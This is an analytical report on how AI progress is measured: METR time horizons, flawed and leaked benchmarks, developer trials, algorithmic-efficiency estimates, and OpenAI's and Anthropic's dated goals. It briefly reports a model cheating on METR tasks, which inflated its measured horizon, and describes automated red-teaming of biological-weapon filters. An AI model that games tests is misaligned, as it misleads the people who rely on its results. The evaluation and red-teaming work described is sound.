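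The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them. The other lengths were estimates. This mattered little while models failed at most long tasks, but by early 2026 they were completing many of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein warned that the description of this estimate as "extremely noisy" was meant literally. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons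 above 16 hours.

Cheating made the range even wider. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment. The lowest figure is the most relevant to readiness, because a customer can't use a repair that passes the tests only by cheating. But it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do those tasks without cheating.

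In November METR published a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The lengths of the new tasks are again estimates.

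METR also tried tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model's ability to complete a week-long task with a checkable answer therefore doesn't show whether it could do a week's work that involves deciding what to work on. METR had already found in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and its follow-up that time horizons grow at similar rates in several fields but differ enormously in length.

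Critics also object to METR's human completion times. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that we learn "almost nothing" from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: the tasks are scored automatically, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and no other people are involved. METR agrees that its task lengths are probably too long for experts, because the people it hired were new to each project. An engineer who knows the payments code may finish a "five-hour" task in one hour. Witkin's conclusion still goes too far, because errors in the lengths could produce a steady rise over several years only if they changed in step with new models.

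### Faulty, leaked and exhausted tests

Other benchmarks have problems that changing the unit of measurement cannot fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI paid programmers to check in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

One task asked for a change to a Python tool, but its tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. An agent could fix the problem and still fail by choosing another name. Other tests checked features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4 per cent comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. An agent that repaired every bug but never guessed these hidden requirements would score about 84 per cent. The error rate among all 500 tasks must be lower than 59 per cent, because OpenAI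 deliberately examined tasks that models had failed.

Contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers get into the training data, raises scores. All the bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects whose fixes are also public, and OpenAI found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task text. A model trained on a fix can also reproduce the right function name. Beyond a certain point, a rising score may show that models are recalling more fixes, not that they are getting better at repairing bugs.

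OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, but it audited that test later in 2026 and found problems there too. The bug-fixing team has reason to worry about its own June test because it uses bugs from public libraries. Keeping those bugs out of the practice data isn't enough if the fixes were in the base model's pretraining data. Bugs reported after the base model's training cutoff would be safer.

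Mathematical benchmarks can contain many errors, even though they should be easier to get right because each problem has a definite answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark it had commissioned from professional mathematicians. It published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in the hardest tier, down from 50.

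That tier then became useless for comparing the best models within three months. The top score was about 5 per cent when Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The gain is evidence of mathematical ability, since the problems were very hard. But two models that score near 100 per cent may still differ greatly, and developers need new problems to measure the difference. A team that plans a two-year project around one benchmark should expect to replace that benchmark.

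### Passing tests and getting merged

Even if the test is sound and the agent has never seen the answer, a patch that passes may still be one that no engineer would accept. In an early check in 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. It passed the projects' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but METR judged that none of its patches could be merged as they stood. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code.

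METR ran a larger comparison in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks in three projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. An agent with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

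After that adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. Agents scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. If engineers also rejected about half of the bug-fixing agent's repairs, they would accept about 35 of the 70 it made in June.

The study covers only three projects, and the agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents also had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a new colleague would, and a maintainer might have accepted many of the rejected patches after one round of changes. The lack of feedback matters less for the payments company, since its agent is supposed to work at night, when no reviewer is available. But some rejections were about style, and an inelegant repair that works may be good enough overnight.

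### Trials with experienced developers

Even patches that need changes could save an engineer time. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

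The developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI, though the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 39 per cent longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. This is a large part of why METR distrusts staff surveys about productivity. The same caution applies to the informal polls that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes, in which users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive.

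The result applies to people who knew their code extremely well and had high standards, which leaves an AI little room to help. It doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers generally, and the tools have changed a great deal since. METR therefore began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
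| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer results rules out zero effect, but METR thought both probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason, presumably the ones on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who joined. Developers who run several agents at once, or do something else while an agent works, also can't easily say how long a task took. In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the study's design.

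METR's newer approach compares people who all have AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody has to give up AI, fewer people have a reason to decline to take part. But the pilot covers a single task with an obvious measure of success, and it can't show how either model compares with no AI.

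### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks have many faults, but these differ from one test to another. A leaked answer raises the score on one benchmark and leaves the rest alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this by combining results from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, much like METR's:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (C − D)))

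C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all three together from many models' scores, without using data on how long tasks take people. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An easy benchmark can drop out of use without interrupting the series, because harder benchmarks overlap with it.

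The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) agrees well with time horizons. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success has come with a gain of about five ECI points. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, those rates imply that horizons double every 4.3 or 3.7 months. The reported doubling time on METR's new tasks was 3.6 months. The five-point figure comes from METR's older tasks, so the comparison is a fair test of whether the trend carried over to the new ones.

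A capability index is weaker evidence about real work, because nearly all its tests have checkable answers and could share the same blind spot. Lewis (2026) also objects in *General capability* that nobody has shown that a point of AI capability is always the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. If so, an index can rank models but can't show that progress has sped up. METR's finding that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 would then depend partly on how the index is built. Still, a ranking is enough to choose which two or three models to test on a customer's own code.

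Results from real work give some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks for its own staff. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates, made by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month, using the midpoint of each task-length range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
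| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Agents clearly got better at real work as their benchmark scores rose. The implied 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, doubled about every five months. That is not much slower than on METR's tasks, though the horizon is still far shorter than a working week. The length of task that agents could handle reliably hardly grew. Naam reaches a similar figure for OpenAI, 16 minutes at 80 per cent success after some adjustments, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too high.

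The calculation is unreliable, since each curve is drawn from only two points and the 80 per cent figure is far below the shortest tasks in the table. Part of the gap also comes from the human times, because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR's contractors were working on unfamiliar code. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But even if the true gap is only tenfold, a customer who took the benchmark figure literally would give the agent jobs much too big for it.

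Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. The payments company's overnight repairs are probably closer to writing that code than to the other two tasks.

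## How is progress in AI software measured apart from hardware?

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by buying more chips or by finding a better way to train on the same chips. Researchers separate the two by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls. If training a model that repairs 50 of 100 bugs took 10^24 calculations last year and takes 2.5 × 10^23 this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. The term "algorithmic" is loose, because the measure also includes gains from better training data.

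Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a factor for software efficiency. A team that doubles its chips and makes its software four times as efficient has eight times the effective compute, so it can train a model that would have taken eight times as many chips with the old methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 and spending on chips by about 2.5. Dividing the tenfold growth by both leaves a factor of about 2.7 for software.

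Algorithmic efficiency is the closest thing software has to a hardware specification, because it gives progress as a single number that people can compare across years. Measuring last year's methods at this year's scale would mean paying for a huge training run that has no other use, so researchers usually estimate efficiency as the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore carries over into the estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to estimating total factor productivity, the growth in economic output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

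Software gains are also hard to separate from hardware gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that buys more chips but then uses only 40 per cent of their peak speed instead of 60, because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then get back to 60 per cent. Someone could call that a 1.5-fold software gain, but an outsider who had already assumed 60 per cent when counting the new chips would count the gain twice.

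### Methods of estimation

The most direct method is to train old and new designs to the same score and compare the compute used. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in 2020 with 15 image classifiers. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. The result depends on the chosen score. An old design can reach an easy score with only a little more compute, so software seems to have contributed little, but the same design might need an enormous amount to reach a hard score, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to software.

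Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead used over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which a model's size N and training data D count for more in later years:

N_eff = N × e^(*g*(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(*h*(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and *g* and *h* are the rates of improvement. If both factors grow 1.7-fold in a year, the compute needed falls to about a third, because compute rises with size multiplied by data. The estimated halving time for the compute needed is about 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a gain of about three times a year.

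The regression assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, later reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. He took seriously the economist Parker Whitfill's objection that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Using updated data, the review gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

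Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the linked-benchmark method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = *k* × ln F + *b*

The value *k* is how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained each generation with one recipe. *k* averaged 0.168 across the three generations. In the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

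The estimate of *k* comes from only twelve Llama models. The first two generations imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, but Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, because compute seems to have raised capability less in that generation and the method attributes the rest to software. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Including the uncertainty in each generation, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 means no software progress.

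In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing score falls. For each of several scores, it fits a line over time through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average.

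### Two years at each rate

Small differences between annual rates become large when they compound:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 9× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most capable models, mostly pretraining | 6× (range 1× to 50×) | 36× (1× to 2,500×) |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 256× |
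| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 3,600× |

Estimates vary partly because definitions differ. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is reasonable when estimating how soon others will be able to copy an ability but misleading when estimating how fast the best models will improve, because a developer can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet. The 2024 estimate also excludes post-training, so it misses the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

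The rest of the difference comes from the data and how people average it. As a check, the 2025 paper tried a method almost identical to MIRI's and got a median of about tenfold a year, with results from 2 to 400. With similar definitions, the central estimates are 10 and 16, which is fairly close given how few models there are. MIRI's figures of 16 and 60 are different averages of the same lines, which fell anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

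A critic in the comments attributed the results to two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Removing both still gave results of 16 and 44. The critic accepted this but added that newer models may be better tuned to benchmarks, and that some use less compute in training because they use more when answering. Those objections seem sound, and they make 60 too high an estimate of software progress in general. MIRI's final estimate for catching up is about 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess in the Epoch review, counting all kinds of training, is 10, with an interval from 2 to 50.

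### Old ideas at larger scale

All these methods treat efficiency as improving with time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether it depends on scale instead. They removed modern components from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Multiplying the components' separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the separate gains partly overlapped. The combined gain is far less than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

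They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. The total gain, extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Switching to Transformers and later correcting the balance between model size and data accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

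Suppose the Transformer is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM at the compute levels of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at those of 2025. Even if everyone had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, a regression would show a tenfold software gain by 2025. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of increasingly large models gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but nothing relative to an ordinary Transformer.

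The extrapolation is very long. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and the review for Epoch AI notes that they projected the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The two big changes still account for most of the gain when the difference in the fitted exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller, which gives some reassurance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because they expected more compute. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find other methods.

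### Better data

Models improved over the past year or so without much growth in training compute, so scale can't explain all of their progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that people mistake better data for better algorithms. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes mainly to its data. He admits that he is arguing from experience without detailed evidence, and proposes settling the question by training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data.

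In a small experiment, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) found that better data cut the compute needed for a fixed test score 12-fold from 2019 to 2025, while better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest recipe and data cut it about 15-fold compared with the oldest pair, or 1.57-fold a year. The gains therefore overlap, since independent gains would have multiplied to about 44-fold.

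That is well below three times a year, and Patel and Han give several reasons to expect a low figure. Their runs used at most 10^19 calculations, too few to show gains that appear at larger scales, and they left out synthetic data. They tested mostly with easy multiple-choice questions. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than design in small models, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of the largest ones.

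Training data that resembles a benchmark's questions raises a model's score for a given amount of compute, which counts as software progress under every method based on benchmarks. A customer such as a payments company benefits from that gain only if the data also resembles its own code.

### What outsiders can see

Hardware is hard to hide because satellite images show data centres and their cooling equipment, permits and grid connections indicate their power, and chip makers report their sales. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the site has about 50,000 chips. If each sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, they could do about 1.6 × 10^26 in 90 days. This is an upper limit for a training run, because the company may be using many of the chips to serve customers or run experiments. Estimates for the whole industry agree fairly well. *From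 AGI to ASI* puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about four times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at five. Over two years, these rates give 16-fold and 25-fold growth.

Outsiders can track progress in AI software through published methods, released models and prices. They can learn a lot from published code. Nanochat, a small open program, trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold drop could be the product of a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning the code to the chips and 8-fold from better data. Only the total drop is measured, but anyone can rerun the code to check the split. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its methods, data and training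 compute secret, as most leading developers do.

Prices can be used to track progress even when a model's technical details are secret. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed capability, though these partly reflect cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. For openly released models, the fall after adjusting for hardware is 3.22-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75). This is similar to the 2024 estimate but does not confirm it, because it measures the cost of running a model rather than training one. Distillation into smaller models may explain most of the fall.

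Visible hardware also becomes a poorer guide to capability as software improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of compute to detect the training of a given capability. If software efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 9,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years.

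### From a trend to a date

Suppose the bug-fixing team estimates from trial runs that it needs 100 times as much effective compute to reach its target, and it can't buy more chips. If software progress triples effective compute each year, the team will wait 4.2 years. If the yearly multiple is 6, 16 or 60, the wait is 2.6, 1.7 or 1.1 years. The figure of 100 is uncertain too, because it depends on a forecast of how bug fixing improves with effective compute, and such forecasts often fail.

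The team also can't count on the average gain every year. In the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, the move to Transformers alone accounted for 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a project could easily start and finish between two big advances. Research takes chips too, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute goes into experiments. If that is right, a team with few chips will have to wait for others to publish better methods. Even with a faster training method, the team would still have to build the test environments and carry out the release review.

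Even a forecast for the whole field needs a very wide interval. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* started with a DeepSeek model from September 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 calculations to train. It predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach about the same score with 1.9 × 10^23. The 80 per cent interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24, a hundredfold range for a one-year forecast.

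## What has happened to the dated goals AI companies set themselves?

AI companies know more about their own software than outside forecasters do, and two have published goals with dates. OpenAI promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had one. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and a log of their outcomes.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the intern in a livestream in October 2025. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes a plan in two phases: the intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Later accounts described the intern differently:

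| Date | What the intern is | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An "automated" research intern | Not specified |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous" intern for tasks that take a person a few days | The system works independently |
| September 2026 | A system for well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | They direct the work |

The March description comes from *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, for which Heaven interviewed the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. "Independently" may therefore have been the journalist's word. The September definition comes from the post in which OpenAI claimed success. A system that works alone for three days needs very different abilities from one that a researcher corrects every hour, even if human direction was arguably implied all along because interns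 have supervisors.

The September definition does not set a required success rate or limit how much help the system can receive. Because of the word "including", a system that mostly does short tasks and occasionally completes a long one would qualify. Two informed judges could read the same records and disagree about whether OpenAI had reached its goal.

### The evidence for the claim

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day its researchers worked. If ten researchers work eight hours each, that comes to 248 hours of agent time. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to this total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) warns that readers may take the figure to mean three additional researchers. OpenAI repeated the figure in an essay for businesses, *The work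 now within reach*, as a sign of how much its own team delegates.

Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time, so the ratio of the two at least tripled in under three months. The agents' success rates rose more slowly. The running time shows that researchers find agents worth using, but it is weak evidence of what the agents can do.

Success rates are more relevant to the question. OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the reported rate could be far from the true one. If 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

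Even in October, a month after the claim, agents failed at 65 per cent of tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours. The intern is supposed to handle tasks that take a few days. Extending the curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's figures gives a success rate of about 17 per cent for a task that takes three working days, though this is a long extrapolation from two points.

In the six months before the claim, researchers also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of 4–8 hours. If that was still true in October, agents completed fewer than 18 in 100 tasks of that length without help. This is consistent with the September definition, which allows for human direction, but it is hard to reconcile with the independence described in March.

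An intervention rate is also ambiguous, because it may fall when agents improve or when researchers stop checking. Companies count interventions differently, too. Anthropic reported that the average number of interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. OpenAI measures the share of successes with at least one intervention, which would stay at 100 per cent if every session went from five interventions to three.

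Some of the most persuasive, if less tidy, evidence in OpenAI's post is about how its researchers get help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers evidently get useful answers from agents, at least about infrastructure.

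OpenAI's claim is probably true under the company's September definition, because even occasional success on a long task would satisfy it. But the evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI has an AI intern that can work alone for several days. Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects the overall pace of research to increase less than these measurements do.

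### What would verify an automated researcher

The goal for March 2028 is no more precise. OpenAI's post describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Heaven describes a group of agents that can handle problems too large or complex for people. A system could match OpenAI's description without coming close to Heaven's.

A verifiable version of the goal could use 30 questions that outside evaluators draw from OpenAI's list of planned projects, so that the test relies on research the company will do anyway. For each question, the system and a small human team would get three months and the same computing budget. The human teams could use AI tools available in September 2026, since few researchers would agree to work without any. An editor would put both reports in the same format, and reviewers would compare them without knowing who wrote them.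 The system would pass if reviewers preferred its report in at least 12 of the 30 pairs.

A system exactly as good as the human teams would pass about nine times in ten, while one expected to win only a quarter of the comparisons would pass about one time in twenty. The evaluators should also record every human intervention, and they should rerun the main experiments because a well-written report can contain a false result.

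Even this test would miss an important part of research, which is choosing the questions. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and very little of its agents' output is high-level planning. If "researcher" includes choosing the questions, the test needs a second part in which the system proposes its own projects. Otherwise, OpenAI should state before 2028 that the term excludes this work.

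An automated researcher should steadily reduce the computation OpenAI needs to train an equally good model. That amount already falls each year, and estimates of how fast vary so widely that outsiders could easily miss a doubling of the rate at one company.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The company hopes publishing them will act as a "forcing function", pushing departments to cooperate on work that none can finish alone. It says that the goals may change, but that it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't meet them.

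The log had twelve entries by 19 October 2026, and Anthropic had added none by 24 November. Ten of them concern the fate of existing goals or the goals that replaced them:

| Outcome | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Choose and begin two "moonshot" security projects | Logged on 2 April |
| Met | Write an internal report on data retention | Finished on 29 March |
| Met, then replaced | Publish a policy roadmap by 1 July | On 8 July Anthropic said its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled this; in October it set two new policy goals |
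| Met early | Build better red-teaming by 1 January 2027 | Logged on 19 October |
| Broadly met | Complete the first phase of the moonshot projects | Logged on 19 October |
| Postponed | The same phase | On 5 May Anthropic moved the date from 15 May to 30 September |
| Reworded | Keep the public version of Claude's Constitution up to date | On 10 July Anthropic changed when the 90-day limit starts |
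| Reworded | "Provable inference", one of the moonshot projects | Became "inference verification" in October |
| Retired | Data retention | On 5 May Anthropic decided not to set a further goal |
| Retired | Uphold Claude's Constitution, by 1 October | Logged on 19 October |

The two other entries corrected a mistyped date and added security goals for data centres and computing platforms.

A small rewording has given Anthropic more time to publish changes to Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic previously had 90 days from a relevant internal update to publish the new text. Now the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on that text, inside or outside the company. If Anthropic changed the text on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 May, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 July. The new rule is reasonable, since publishing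 a text that no deployed model has been trained on could mislead people. But Anthropic called the change a clarification, even though it made the deadline easier to meet.

### Isolated networks, red-teaming and alignment

One of the moonshot projects was to find out what Anthropic's work would be like under extreme security, with systems on networks cut off from the outside. Ten days before the first phase was due, the company postponed it by four and a half months to put the resources into more ordinary security improvements. Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

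By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run its usual workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had also looked at the systems that would take longest to change and listed the security controls it would need. The work was useful because it changed Anthropic's plans, and the company now intended to put some systems that run its models into isolated environments in the near future. But the team had mostly left out the physical security that would go with an isolated network, and the log doesn't give the size of the productivity loss. "Broadly achieved" seems fair for a feasibility study, but it would be far too generous if the goal had been a secure network.

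The other project was to check that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, which would reveal tampering. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live service. During the project it began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one harmless glitch. The company dropped the name "provable inference" because there are several ways to get the same assurance.

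Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's goal in May was a method that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays for successful attacks. Between April and September, the company compared an automated system with bounty hunters at attacking its filters meant to block questions about biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The automated system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

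The result is unlikely to be luck. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same eight questions, but if each question were a coin toss, the chance of winning all eight would still be only 1 in 256. The result is narrower than the goal, because the test covered only biology and beating the best submission on each question is not quite the same as beating everything that hundreds of people found. Anthropic judged the results itself and has promised a fuller account.

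For its alignment goal, Anthropic planned in May to check its training data systematically against the constitution, assess its models' behaviour, use research into their inner workings, and test its methods on deliberately misaligned models. It did most of this, but published less than planned about the tests on misaligned models. It stopped the routine check of training data because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the whole goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective.

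Dropping a useless check is sensible, but a check may find nothing either because the data is clean or because the check is poor. Anthropic could tell which by planting 50 flawed examples and counting how many the check catches, but the log has no record of such a test. The roadmap still lists "systematic alignment audits" among the things Anthropic expects to be doing by the time AI could automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. Because Anthropic retired the goal, its commitment to these audits no longer has a date.

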